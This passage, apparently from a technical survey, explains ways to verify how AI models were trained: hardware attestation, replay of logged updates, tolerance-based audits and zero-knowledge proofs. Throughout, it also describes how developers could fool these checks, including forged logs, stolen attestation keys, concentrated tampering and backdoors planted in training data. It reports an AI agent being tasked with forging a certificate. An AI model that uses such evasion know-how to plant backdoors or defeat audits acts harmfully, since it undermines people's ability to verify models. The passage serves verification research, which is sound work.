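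Separate enclaves measure other properties, such as a model's accuracy on a test set or the proportion of women in a dataset. The shared hashes let a verifier combine the results. If one quote shows that model B was trained on dataset A, and another gives the proportion of women in dataset A, the verifier learns the proportion of women in model B's training data without seeing the data. Duddu and colleagues say their system can attest any property a Python program can measure. In the running example, an enclave could search the whole training set for 50-token passages that also appear in the benchmark, and sign the result. The developer would keep its data private, and the verifier would only need to inspect the search program.

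In the tests, hashing and signing added only 0.035 seconds (0.32%) to an 11-second training job and 1.4 seconds to a job of nearly 11 hours. But the baseline was training inside the enclave, so these figures exclude the enclave's own overhead. The tests also ran on an ordinary processor, with no GPU. The largest model had 14.7 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as the running example, and a text classifier with only 2 million took 59 hours to train.

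*Atlas* (2025) covers more of a model's life by chaining signed records from one stage to the next. According to Vandendriessche and colleagues, it uses TDX, Intel's newer technology for protecting a whole virtual machine, and records each step in a ledger where any later change can be detected. *Atlas* leaves support for combining several models into one to future work, though developers already need it when they merge checkpoints.

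### Attested training on several GPUs

Large models need GPUs, and recent NVIDIA GPUs can join a trusted execution environment. The main processor runs a protected virtual machine, the GPU starts in a confidential mode, and the hardware encrypts the traffic between them. A remote party checks two signed reports, one on the virtual machine and one on the GPU, before trusting the system. These reports attest to the software present at launch, but the training program still has to hash its data and weights and get those hashes signed, as Laminator's does.

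Encryption slows training mainly where GPUs exchange data. When several GPUs train one model on different parts of a batch, they must combine their gradients at every update. Usually, n GPUs pass pieces of the gradients around a ring in 2(n − 1) steps. At each step, every GPU encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives, so each exchange takes 4(n − 1) cryptographic operations per GPU. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, counted 142 exchanges per update for GPT-2-XL, a 2019 language model. With four GPUs, that is 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations per GPU for each update. Sending the gradients in fewer, larger pieces greatly reduced the slowdown.

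Lee and colleagues had to emulate the encryption with their own programs because NVIDIA had not released the drivers for this use. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) later measured the actual encryption by running the same training jobs with the protection on and off, on one machine with eight B200 GPUs.

| Hardware | Training job | Time relative to unprotected training |
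|---|---|---|
| 4 GPUs, emulated encryption | Average over six models, default settings | 8.7 times |
| 4 GPUs, emulated encryption | GPT-2-XL, default settings | 41.6 times |
| 4 GPUs, emulated encryption | GPT-2-XL, larger pieces | 3.0 times |
| 8 B200 GPUs | 41 billion parameters, 16-bit numbers | 1.13 times |
| 8 B200 GPUs | 41 billion parameters, 8-bit numbers | 1.24 times |
| 8 B200 GPUs | About 43 billion parameters, only some active for each token | 1.11 times |

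The newer figures are the better guide to current hardware, though the two sets are not strictly comparable because the studies divided the work among the GPUs differently. Lee and colleagues also trained GPT-2-XL on one example per GPU at a time, which leaves very little computation relative to the time spent communicating. They had checked their emulation against real hardware only on a single GPU, where there is no communication between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which is some reason to want an independent replication. They also measured only speed and assumed that the security held.

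Neither study measured training across several machines. Asad and Grunseid say this should be harder because confidential mode blocks the direct route that GPUs in different machines normally use to exchange data. The data has to go through the main processors instead, over an encrypted channel that carried about 10 gigabytes per second in their tests. A new standard called TDISP should reopen the direct route, but the hardware and drivers they used do not support it yet.

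Olmo 3's largest model was trained on 1,024 GPUs, or 128 machines of this size. These measurements don't show whether the 13% slowdown would hold at that scale. If it did, protection would have added about a week to the 56 days and about $360,000 to the cost, which a company could afford. A certificate for such a run would also have to link 128 sets of attestations and show that the machines exchanged gradients only with one another.

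### Where hardware evidence can fail

Every attestation depends on a key inside a chip and on the manufacturer's assurance that the key belongs to a genuine chip. A customer who hires a contractor will probably accept that assurance from Intel or NVIDIA, but a government checking a foreign rival may not, particularly if the rival could compel the manufacturer to certify a false key.

Someone can also steal a key. The Hacker News (2025) reported that researchers with physical access to servers had used an attack called TEE.fail to extract secret attestation keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines. With a stolen key, a cheat can sign attestations for work that ran without protection. SecurityWeek explains that the attack also affects NVIDIA's GPUs because their attestation relies on the protected virtual machines of those processors. Intel and AMD published advisories, but SC Media reports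 that neither intends to issue mitigations.

This matters more for training certificates than for most uses of confidential computing. A cloud customer usually wants protection from a cloud company that has a reputation to lose and little interest in any one customer's data. The prover of a training certificate often owns the machines. It has a strong motive to cheat and can work on the hardware unsupervised for months.

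Duddu and colleagues reply that many published attacks on these environments leak private data, which does not make a certificate false. They accept that a leaked attestation key would, but leave that problem to the manufacturers. That is reasonable for a research paper, but it gives a verifier nothing to rely on until the manufacturers solve it. A more practical answer is to keep the prover away from the machines by training in a data centre that an independent company runs and guards. This suits a contractor much better than a government or a frontier developer with its own data centres. Proposed governance processors such as FlexHEG would instead add dedicated tamper-resistant hardware, while zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust a chip but require much more computation.

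Software can be a weak point even when the hardware is secure. The attested system can include an operating system, GPU drivers, Python and a machine-learning library, totaling millions of lines of code. Its hash identifies that exact code, including any bugs. If a malicious data file exploits a flaw to take control during training, the measurement made at launch does not change. Vandendriessche and colleagues prefer to restrict what users can run first and add secure hardware later. Mithril Security publishes its code and asks the community to inspect it. Inspection helps only if people can confirm that the public code produces the attested image. Results for ordinary software are encouraging. Liu and Tsai cite tests in which independent builds reproduced over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a large free operating system.

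Bad inputs are the hardest case, because the system can certify them even when every part works perfectly. If someone planted a backdoor in the training data before the first hash, the record will accurately show that the model trained on the poisoned files. Duddu and colleagues propose having an outside organisation certify a dataset's quality and linking its certificate to the attestations. That could work for a standard image collection that thousands of researchers have used. But for 100 billion tokens of web text, the certifier would have to rely on automated filters, which can miss planted documents.

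## Checking a run by repeating parts of it

A verifier who trusts neither the developer's claims nor its chips can repeat some of the training and check whether the results match. Repeating all of it would take as much computation as the original run. Repeating 1% takes about 1% as much, and would almost always catch some kinds of cheating but almost never catch others.

### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, set out the basic protocol. For the 2-billion-parameter model of the running example, it would work like this:

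1. The developer draws the starting weights at random from a stated distribution, or starts from a model that has a proof of its own.
2. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint every 1,000 updates and logs the settings and the contents of each batch, in order.
3. Afterwards, the verifier picks some of the 100 intervals between checkpoints.
4. For each of these, the verifier loads the checkpoint at the start, feeds in the logged batches and makes the same 1,000 updates.
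5. The verifier measures the distance between the resulting weights and the developer's next checkpoint, and accepts the interval if hardware noise could explain the difference.

The developer trains as before and only has to keep the log and about 2.4 terabytes of checkpoints. Repeating each interval takes the verifier 1% of the original computation. Jia and colleagues' verifier prioritizes the intervals where the weights changed most, which is also where replacing all the weights at once would show up.

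The training log had two intended uses. It could settle who trained a released model, because someone who steals the model has its final weights but not its training history. It could also let a company that spreads training over strangers' computers check that each computer did its share.

Jia and colleagues argued that a forger would have to do at least as much work as an honest trainer. They analyzed a forger who starts from the finished weights and works backwards to a plausible random start, and found that inverting the updates takes at least as much computation as making them. This did not rule out other ways to forge a log. Later researchers built logs that pass the check with less computation than honest training requires, as Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues note in *SciCheck* (2026).

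Newer designs still repeat logged intervals, but they leave a forger less room:

- The developer commits to the log before anyone chooses what to check. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, have the developer publish a hash-tree root that covers every record. The auditor then selects updates using a random number that a public service releases afterwards. (Their prototype draws the number locally.)
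- Each checkpoint holds everything the next update depends on. Besides the weights, that means the optimizer's averages, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generator and the place in the dataset.
- The intervals have to join up. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, store the run as a single sequence of states, in which the end of one interval is the start of the next. The sequence has to begin at the declared starting model and end at the delivered one.
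- The comparison is stricter. The verifier demands either an exact match or a difference within limits measured on honest runs.

Checking that the segments join up is easy to overlook. Nguyen and colleagues admit that their protocol doesn't require this check, so someone could cheat by committing to segments of one run and handing over the model from another.

### The odds of catching a false update

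Suppose the verifier repeats each update with probability p, choosing independently and in a way the developer can't predict. Suppose also that repeating a false update always exposes it. One false update then escapes with probability 1 − p. If there are k of them, all k escape with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the verifier catches at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| False updates (k) | 1% of updates checked | 5% checked | 10% checked |
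|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 23% | 41% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 500 | 99.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The formula depends on how many updates are false, not on the length of the run. Even very sparse checks will catch a contractor who skipped a third of the training.

Small, concentrated deviations are harder to catch. If a developer trains on a benchmark in only one update, a verifier would have to repeat 95% of the training to have a 95% chance of catching it. Backdoors may also be hard to catch this way, because the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs seems to depend little on model size, and a single batch of a million tokens has room for a thousand documents of a thousand tokens each.

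In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma report that checking only 1% of updates is nearly certain to detect tampering when enough data is altered to count as meaningful poisoning. But they spread the tampering evenly over the run, which makes k large. If an attacker packed it into five updates, it would escape detection about 95% of the time. Five updates may not be enough to plant the behaviour, but a developer who controls the learning rate has some influence over that.

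The formula also assumes that the verifier can check any single update. With a checkpoint only every 1,000 updates, checking update 56,789 means loading the checkpoint at 56,000 and repeating the next 789 updates. A verifier who picked 1,000 updates at random would have to repeat about nine tenths of the run. Repeating whole intervals makes more sense, but then k has to be the number of intervals that contain a false update. A hundred false updates scattered at random would fall in about 63 of the 100 intervals, so a verifier who repeats one interval has a 63% chance of finding a false update. If all hundred are in the same interval, the chance is 1%.

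Nguyen and colleagues measured these odds on small networks with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. Their verifier repeated ten randomly chosen segments of 50 updates each. When a tenth of the run was fabricated, between 31% and 49% of cheats passed, depending on the type of network, compared with at most 35% (0.9¹⁰) under the formula. When half the run was fabricated, none passed. They calculate that repeating 29 segments would catch 95% of runs with a tenth fabricated. A cheat who tampered with a single segment had only a 1.5% to 12% chance of being caught.

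### Choosing what to repeat

A verifier could try to improve these odds by checking the parts of the log that look unusual. Xia and colleagues tried this on fine-tuning jobs that use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. Their auditor ranks the updates by how sharply the reported error changed and how far the weights moved. It then makes most of its checks among the highest-ranked updates and the rest at random.

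For two kinds of tampering with the learning rate, guided checks cut the time for a full audit by 49% and 67% compared with purely random checks. But when the developer skipped updates and none of the skipped ones ranked high, the guided audit took 38% longer than a random one. In trial runs on a 7-billion-parameter model, the top group contained 9 of 15 tampered learning rates but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. Xia and colleagues also chose the number of checks knowing where they had put the false updates, which a real auditor wouldn't know. And the developer writes the log, so a careful cheat can report smooth numbers. Guided checks are useful alongside random ones but can't replace them.

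SciCheck's results support the same conclusion. Before repeating any segments, its verifier trains a reference model to learn what an honest run's gradient statistics look like. This worked well against some attacks that distort every gradient. But cheats who fabricated part of a run by copying their own earlier statistics, with a little noise added, were nearly indistinguishable from honest developers. The best of three detectors ranked a fabricated run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the useful checking came from repeating segments, which took under 1.5 seconds per submission. Training the reference model made the whole procedure require 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the network, so the method in its present form makes little sense for large models.

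### Why honest runs differ

Honest repetitions of a run end in different weights because of rounding. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant decimal digits, and the computer rounds every result to fit. Above 16,777,216 (2²⁴) the format can't represent every whole number, so 16,777,217 becomes 16,777,216 again. The result of an addition therefore depends on its order:

(16777216 + 1) − 16777216 = 0

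(16777216 − 16777216) + 1 = 1

A GPU splits each large sum among thousands of parallel threads and then combines the pieces. Different types of GPU have different numbers of computing units, so they divide the work differently, and delays in fetching data from memory can also change the order of the additions. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that three types of NVIDIA GPU produced different models even with the same software version, the same seed and the software's deterministic options. The differences start out tiny but grow, because each update computes its gradient from weights that are already slightly different.

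A verifier who compares hashes will therefore reject honest developers, while one who allows for some difference gives dishonest developers some room to cheat. Developers can avoid part of the problem by running operations in a fixed order on one type of GPU, though this usually slows training. With deterministic settings, Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 fine-tuning updates bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. This helps if the verifier has matching hardware, but a verifier with a different generation of chips needs another remedy.

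### Exact replay by recording the rounding

Srivastava and colleagues make different GPUs produce identical results. Both the trainer and the auditor compute in 64-bit arithmetic and round to 32 bits after each intermediate step, such as one layer of the network. Differences between GPUs first appear in the last digits of the 64-bit result, so rounding usually removes them.

Rounding fails to make the trainer's and auditor's results match when a value lies close to the point where rounding switches direction. For example, if the trainer's GPU gives 2.4999 and the auditor's gives 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives the trainer 2 and the auditor 3. The trainer therefore logs "down" for this value, and the auditor follows the log and also gets 2.

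The trainer logs a rounding direction only for values far enough from a whole number, because copying every rounding decision would create new errors. If the trainer's GPU gives 3.0001 and the auditor's gives 2.9999, both would normally round to 3, but an auditor who rounded down as the trainer did would get 2. The method works as long as the GPUs never differ by more than a certain margin, which Srivastava and colleagues chose from experiments with common network operations.

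Once honest runs match exactly, hashes are enough to compare them. The trainer puts a hash of every checkpoint into a hash tree. If a client becomes suspicious, an auditor repeats the training, builds a second tree and compares the roots. If the roots differ, the two parties compare hashes further down the tree until they find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. With 100 checkpoints, this takes at most seven comparisons. A judge then repeats only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it to find out which party is wrong. A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash by the deadline fails the audit.

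This arrangement protects both sides, because an auditor can't convict a trainer of cheating by assertion alone. It also catches a single false update with certainty, whereas a random check of 1% of the run would almost always miss it. However, the auditor has to repeat the entire run, and only the judge can repeat just a part. The scheme suits cases where audits are rare and the threat of one keeps trainers honest.

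Srivastava and colleagues achieved exact matches across three types of GPU when training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The model in the running example is 17 times as large as that GPT-2 model. The rounding logs also take up space, but the researchers estimate that proof-of-learning would need over 140 times as much storage to compare weights at every update, and would still make some errors.

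### A tolerance fitted to honest runs

OVIG allows for differences between honest runs and measures how large they are. Su and colleagues designed it for customers who pay an outside company to fine-tune a model but don't trust the company. Before the job starts, someone trains honestly for a short while and repeats that training on several types of GPU. The differences between these repetitions set the limits for the audit.

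The developer then trains the model and commits to its state at the end of each interval of s updates. A committee picks intervals at random and repeats them. At the end of each repeated interval, the committee has two sets of weights, its own and the developer's. It computes the gradient of the same batch at both and takes the difference between the gradients for each weight.

Proof-of-learning would compare the weights themselves and reduce the comparison to a single distance. Su and colleagues give two reasons for not doing that. Steps such as clipping, which limits the size of an update, can shrink the traces of tampering before they reach the weights. And a single distance can hide a large change to a few weights among millions of unchanged ones. They look at percentiles instead. For each percentile r on a list from 1 to 100, the audit requires

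P(r) ≤ B(r)

where P(r) is the r-th percentile of the differences found in the audit and B(r) is the limit from the honest runs, multiplied by a safety factor of 3. The audit applies this test to the absolute differences and again to the differences relative to the size of the gradient.

Su and colleagues calibrated the limits on nine types of NVIDIA GPU and one type of AMD GPU, using two language models, an image classifier and an image generator. Without the safety factor, the limits falsely rejected 0.433% of honest updates in the worst setting. They also tested, with the safety factor applied, whether limits from one job would work on another. The limits rejected at most 0.1% of honest intervals when the jobs differed in which layers they trained or how long their inputs were. Limits from a set of mathematics problems rejected 1.1% of honest intervals on a set of general instructions.

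The detection formula also applies to false rejections, so even low rates add up over many intervals. In one setting that Su and colleagues recommend, the committee opens 25 intervals. If each has a 1.1% chance of a false rejection, and the chances are independent, about 24% of honest developers would fail the audit. Even at 0.1% per interval, 2.5% would fail. For the scheme's finances, Su and colleagues assume a false-rejection rate of 0.5% for the whole audit. They call that conservative, but it seems optimistic for any job that reuses limits from another one. Anyone using the scheme would do well to recalibrate the limits for each job and to repeat a failed interval before punishing a developer.

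The limits did separate honest work from the cheating that Su and colleagues tried. They dropped a tenth of each batch, reused old gradients, computed at lower precision than declared, and altered small parts of the input. The audit rejected every interval they had tampered with. They also tested a developer who knows the limits and steers the model towards chosen wrong answers while staying inside them. On a 4-billion-parameter language model, this steering succeeded for 86% of the targets with no check in place and for none under OVIG's limits. A single distance between weights, as in proof-of-learning, stopped it when the verifier compared states after every update. With intervals of 2,000 updates, the attack succeeded every time. (A test based on memorisation of the training data did not reduce the 86% at all.)

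Long intervals make the scheme practical. For a fine-tuning job of a million updates, storing the state after every update would take 90.6 tebibytes, while storing it every 2,000 updates takes 46.5 gibibytes. When a committee of five checks 5% of these longer intervals, verification adds 14.3% to the job's computation. That figure excludes the calibration, and the job trained only 24.9 million of the model's 4 billion weights. Su and colleagues estimate that recording the rounding, as Srivastava and colleagues do, would require 4.75 times as much extra computation for this job and about 1,150 times as much storage.

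Su and colleagues claim only that OVIG catches "gradient-visible deviations", meaning cheating that pushes the differences past the limits. They exclude attacks on the optimizer's state and warn that the limits may not hold after a big change to the model, software or hardware. The committee also sees the data, and OVIG depends on most of its members being honest.

The detection results also apply only to intervals the committee opens. If it opens 5% of them, a developer who tampers with one interval goes undetected 95% of the time. Su and colleagues therefore require the developer to put down a deposit, which the developer loses if an audit fails. With a 5% chance of detection and a 0.5% chance of false rejection, their formula requires a deposit of roughly 21 times the cheat's gain from an undetected deviation, before counting the payment for the job and any saved computing costs. That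 is workable for a contractor trying to save a few hundred dollars, and the deposit in their example is about $493. But a backdoor in a widely used model could be worth millions to whoever planted it, and no contractor will put down twenty times that.

### Training Witnesses: repeating updates during the run

In all of these schemes, somebody has to store the checkpoints and somebody else needs the hardware to repeat the intervals. Liu and Sharma move the repetition into the training run. A program on the developer's own machine records every update and repeats about 1% of them on the spot, while the necessary data is still at hand. The verifier only has to read the resulting certificate. For each update:

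1. The recording program notes a short summary of the weights, a hash of the optimizer's state and two hashes of the batch.
2. The training code makes the update.
3. The recording program notes the summary of the new weights and the hash of the new optimizer state.
4. It computes a pseudo-random number from everything recorded so far. If the number falls below 0.01, it restores the old state, repeats the update and compares the results.
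5. It signs the record and links it to the previous one.

The developer has to commit to each update's result before the random number exists, so it can't limit its cheating to the updates that will go unchecked. Since the program can repeat any single update, the detection formula applies to individual updates, not to intervals of a thousand.

The summary of the weights is the main invention. Hashing all the weights after every update would be far too slow. The program instead multiplies each weight matrix θ by a fixed matrix Q with fewer columns:

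r = θQ

Applying the matrix Q turns each row of weights into a shorter row of numbers, called a sketch. Suppose a row has three weights and the sketch keeps only their sum. Anyone who changes one weight changes the sum, so they have to alter a second weight to hide it. In general, if the sketch keeps l numbers per row, a hidden change has to alter at least l + 1 weights in any row it touches. With 20 numbers for a row of 2,000 weights, that means at least 21 weights. The verifier can also apply Q to the released model and check that the result matches the record.

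For the data, the program combines an ordinary hash of the batch with rolling hashes of every short passage in it. A rolling hash treats the tokens in a passage as the digits of one long number. If three tokens have the numbers 4, 7 and 2, their hash in base 10 is 472. To move along by one token, to 7, 2 and 9, the program subtracts 400, multiplies by 10 and adds 9, which gives 729. In practice, the program uses a large base and keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime. Each move takes so little work that the program can hash every passage.

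The signatures form a chain. Each record contains a hash of the one before it. The program uses each signing key once, derives the next key from it and discards the old one, so someone who later gets the current key can't rewrite earlier records.

A developer might also try to hide data in the training code. If the code for an update contained the benchmark, the model could learn from it without the batch hashes revealing this. The system therefore extracts the compiled update program, puts its hash in the certificate, and measures its size to check whether it could hold a dataset.

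### How well it works

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters. With 1% of updates checked, training the largest model took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. Those tests used two GPUs and 100 million tokens, a thousandth of the running example's dataset. The setting was also favourable, because the program could do its copying while the GPUs exchanged data. Nobody has tried the system at the scale of Olmo 3's largest model, but if the 19% held there, certification would add between ten and eleven days to the 56-day run and about $520,000 to its cost.

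In the experiments, the system caught added, removed and substituted training data about as often as the simple formula predicts. The guarantee that Liu and Sharma actually prove is weaker. When the program repeats an update, it compares the whole optimizer state, but for the weights it compares only the sketch and one weight picked at random. If a cheat changed the weights in a way that left both the sketch and the optimizer state correct, the check would succeed only if it happened to pick an altered weight. In the worst case, the chance of catching one false update is therefore

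p × (share of weights altered)

If the cheat alters 10% of the weights, a 1% check has a 0.1% chance of catching each such update. Over a hundred such updates, the chance of catching at least one is about 10%, compared with 63% under the simple formula.

Liu and Sharma looked for attacks of this sort. They adjusted the weights of a 100-million-parameter model to change its output on chosen texts, using only changes that would leave the sketch unaltered in exact arithmetic. The sketch detected every attempt they plotted, and the attempts that disturbed it least also changed the model's behaviour least. This is reassuring, but the detections may be partly due to rounding errors, which a cheat with more time might learn to control.

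Developers also shouldn't be able to keep retraining until the random checks happen to miss the false updates. To prevent this, the verifier registers one attempt for each certificate and counts an abandoned run as a failure. Liu and Sharma add that retrying would be impractical because it would take about 100 full training runs to get one past the checks. By their formula, that figure applies only to a run with about 460 false updates, and a run with one false update would have a 99% chance of passing on the first attempt.

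### The program the developer must not break

The recording program runs on a machine that the developer controls, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer may tamper with the training script, the memory and the storage. A certificate is therefore reliable only if something also prevents the developer from changing the recording program or copying its signing keys to forge a certificate.

In the version that the paper's proofs assume, a cryptographic system would show that the recording program ran correctly. This requires no trust in the developer's machine but far more computation. In the version that Liu and Sharma built and timed, they instead obfuscated the program by scrambling its code and mixing the secret keys into it. Someone with a copy should find it very hard to understand the program, extract the keys or alter it without spoiling the certificate, but they describe this as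 an engineering assumption. Part of the system also shares a Python process with the developer's code, and they call their protections there "best-effort".

Liu and Sharma tested the obfuscation by giving a copy of the software to an AI agent running on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and telling it to produce a valid certificate for a model trained on undeclared data. The agent failed after eight hours. They say this was not a professional security audit. The same obstacles might well stop a contractor with a deadline, but they may not stop a company or government with skilled staff and months to work on it. Such an attacker would need to succeed only once, since anyone with the extracted keys could then sign false certificates for other runs. Secure hardware has a similar weak point in its attestation keys, but attacking it requires physical access to a server and some equipment, whereas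 attacking the software requires only a copy of it.

The 1.19 figure therefore applies to the version with the weaker guarantee. The stronger guarantee also requires cryptographic proofs of the recording program's work.

### What the certificate covers

The checks a verifier can run depend on what the developer discloses. In what Liu and Sharma call open training, outsiders have the data, the procedure and the model. A verifier can then match the dataset against the hashes of every update to detect both undeclared additions and declared data that the developer left out. For a customer who supplied the data, this is the full check.

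With open weights, outsiders have the model but not the training data. They can confirm that the certificate belongs to the model and search the hashes for any text they already have, such as a benchmark, but they can't tell what the rest of the data was.

Liu and Sharma have set up a public leaderboard on this basis. Developers send the certificate to it while they train, and the site checks the records as they arrive and looks up the data hashes in a collection of known datasets. Readers can see which datasets the site recognised and how much of the training text comes from them. Developers can also submit a signed record of a model's test answers, but the leaderboard doesn't check the developers' scoring.

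## Cryptographic proofs of training

In principle, a developer can prove how it trained a model without revealing its data or weights. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the statement is that a given procedure, run on a committed dataset, produced a committed set of weights. The verifier sees only the commitments and the proof. It has to trust the cryptography and the software that checks the proof, but not a chip maker, a platform operator or a recording program. However, proving a computation takes far more work than doing it.

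### One update as equations

The developer first commits to the dataset and the starting weights. It then has to write each update as a list of equations, called constraints.

The smallest possible model has one weight, w, and predicts wx for an input x. If the right answer is y, the squared error is (wx − y)². Suppose w = 3, x = 2, y = 10 and the learning rate is 1/8. The model predicts 6, which is 4 too low. The gradient is 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16, so the update moves the weight to 3 + 16/8 = 5. The constraints are:

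| Constraint | With the numbers |
|---|---|
| p = w·x | 6 = 3 × 2 |
| e = p − y | −4 = 6 − 10 |
| g = 2·e·x | −16 = 2 × (−4) × 2 |
| 8·(w − w′) = g | 8 × (3 − 5) = −16 |

Here w′ is the new weight. If the prover claimed that w′ was 6, the left side of the last equation would be −24 and the equation would not hold.

A verifier who could see the numbers would simply check all four lines. But the numbers are secret, and a real update has trillions of constraints. The proof system therefore combines them into one check. Let d₁ to d₄ be the differences between the two sides of each equation. After the prover has committed to all its numbers, the verifier picks a random number r, and the prover has to show that

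d₁ + d₂r + d₃r² + d₄r³ = 0

If every constraint holds, all the differences are zero and so is the sum. If any constraint fails, the sum is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most three, which equals zero for at most three values of r. Proof systems use whole numbers and keep only the remainder after division by a large prime, often one of about 256 bits, so r has roughly 10⁷⁷ possible values. A prover who cheated on a computation with a trillion constraints would therefore pass the check with a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁵. The prover reveals only random combinations of its committed numbers, mixed with other random numbers that hide the originals.

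Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying matrices, and each entry of the result is a long sum. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains sumcheck, the usual shortcut for checking such sums. It reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds of questions and answers, so a sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds. The prover still has to process every term.

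### From one update to a whole run

The proof of a run has to show that each update starts from the weights the previous one produced, so it uses the commitment to w′ as the starting commitment for the next update. Further constraints repeat the hash-tree check inside the proof to show that the batch came from the committed dataset.

A hundred thousand separate proofs would be inconvenient to store and check. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so the prover can write that check as constraints too. The proof for the second update then covers both that update and a successful check of the first proof, the proof for the third covers a check of the second proof, and so on. The verifier checks only the final proof, whose size doesn't depend on the number of updates.

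A prover who may choose the random seed could train with many seeds, keep the model it likes best, and honestly prove that run. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) warn in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* that this can bias the model even though the prover ran the training algorithm correctly. Setting the seed from a public random number, drawn after the prover commits to the data, would remove most of the prover's freedom to pick a favorable run.

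### Why the proofs cost so much

The single-weight example worked neatly because every number in it was whole. Real training uses fractions, which most proof systems store in fixed-point form, as whole numbers with an agreed scale. With two decimal places, 1.23 becomes 123 and 4.56 becomes 456. Their product is 56,088, which has four decimal places, so the prover has to round it to 561. To show that it rounded correctly, it supplies the remainder and proves that

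56,088 = 100 × 561 − 12

and that −12 lies between −50 and 50. The second part is surprisingly awkward, because remainders modulo a prime have no natural order and "less than" isn't a single equation. The prover has to break the number into bits or find it in a table of allowed values. It has to do something like this wherever the calculation rounds.

Lookup tables handle non-linear functions such as exponentials, which a few multiplications and additions can't express exactly. The system commits in advance to a table of every valid input-output pair, and the prover shows that each pair it used is in the table. For 16-bit inputs, the table has 65,536 rows.

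The optimizer adds more work. For each weight, Adam updates two running averages, takes a square root and divides. The prover can supply the square root and prove that its square is close enough to the original number, but it also has to commit to the new averages, which in the running example means 6 billion numbers after every update. Xia and colleagues cite a hash-based system that took 463 seconds on a high-end server processor to commit to about 268 million numbers and prove a statement about them. At that rate, the commitments alone would take almost three hours per update, though specialised hardware would be faster.

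Proving training also takes a lot of memory, because the proof has to account for every intermediate value, most of which ordinary training discards almost immediately. Xia and colleagues report that their prover allocated about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total for one fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model. The job fit on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover handled one layer at a time.

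### The systems so far

The idea got its name from *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, a 2023 paper by Garg and colleagues. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), they formulated the idea and took early measurements of which parts of training take the most computing resources to prove. They used logistic regression models, which have no hidden layers. Also in 2023, zkDL extended proofs to image networks with tens of millions of parameters.

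Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues then solved the problem of joining the proofs of many updates efficiently in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024). They tested their system, Kaizen, on an image classifier with 10 million parameters, trained on 16 images at a time. Each update took 15 minutes to prove, 24 times faster than with general-purpose methods of joining proofs. Proving one pass through a dataset of 50,000 images would still take about 33 days. The finished proof is only 1.63 megabytes, and a verifier can check it in 130 milliseconds however long the training lasted.

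ZkAudit (2024) used such a proof as the basis for audits. The developer first proves that its committed weights came from training on its committed data. An auditor can later ask for the result of any function of the data and weights, along with a proof that the result is right. The function could be the same search for benchmark passages that Laminator could run in an enclave, but the auditor wouldn't have to trust a chip.

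Later systems prove updates to language models hundreds of times larger than Kaizen's, but only by using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged. The prover can therefore commit to those weights once and reuse the commitment.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes proofs that also enforce rules about data. A developer who used a forbidden example, skipped or reordered updates, changed a setting or exceeded a quota for some type of data could not produce a valid proof. Where the constraints approximate the real calculation, the guarantee holds within tolerances. The system can combine the proofs of all the updates into a single certificate.

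VeriLoRA (2026) proves an entire update, including the gradients, for models with up to 13 billion parameters. Its developers report a slowdown of about a thousandfold. Xia and colleagues reran its code, and one of them, Taotao Wang, had also worked on VeriLoRA.

| System | What it trains | Time to prove one update | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | Image classifier, 10 million parameters, all weights | 15 minutes | 0.13 seconds |
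| Verifiable fine-tuning (2025) | Language model, LoRA weights only | 17–31 seconds on 2–4 GPUs | under 0.2 seconds |
| VeriLoRA (2026), original figures | Language models, 3–13 billion parameters, LoRA weights only | 122–249 seconds on one GPU | — |
| VeriLoRA, run again by Xia and colleagues | 7 billion parameters, 2,048 tokens | 253 seconds on one GPU | 40 seconds |
| VeriLoRA, run again by Xia and colleagues | 13 billion parameters, 2,048 tokens | 327 seconds on one GPU | 47 seconds |

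The new measurements gave a slowdown of between 5,000 and 11,100 times for the 7-billion-parameter model, which is much worse than a thousand. But the larger figure is hard to believe, because it implies that the ordinary update took 253/11,100 seconds, or 23 milliseconds. Running 2,048 tokens forward through 7 billion weights takes about 2.9 × 10¹³ operations, which would take the GPU over 90 milliseconds even at its peak rate of about 3 × 10¹⁴ per second. The ordinary update that Xia and colleagues timed therefore can't have covered the whole model. If the proof did cover it, the real slowdown was probably no more than about 1,400 times, close to the original claim.

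At a thousandfold slowdown, a training job that takes four days would take eleven years to prove on the same machine, and proving Olmo 3's largest run would have cost nearly $3 billion. Full training would also be harder to prove than LoRA, because every update changes all the weights. In VeriLoRA, committing to the original model took between 156 and 554 seconds. A prover of full training would have to make new commitments to the weights 100,000 times in the running example.

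### Proving something about the result instead

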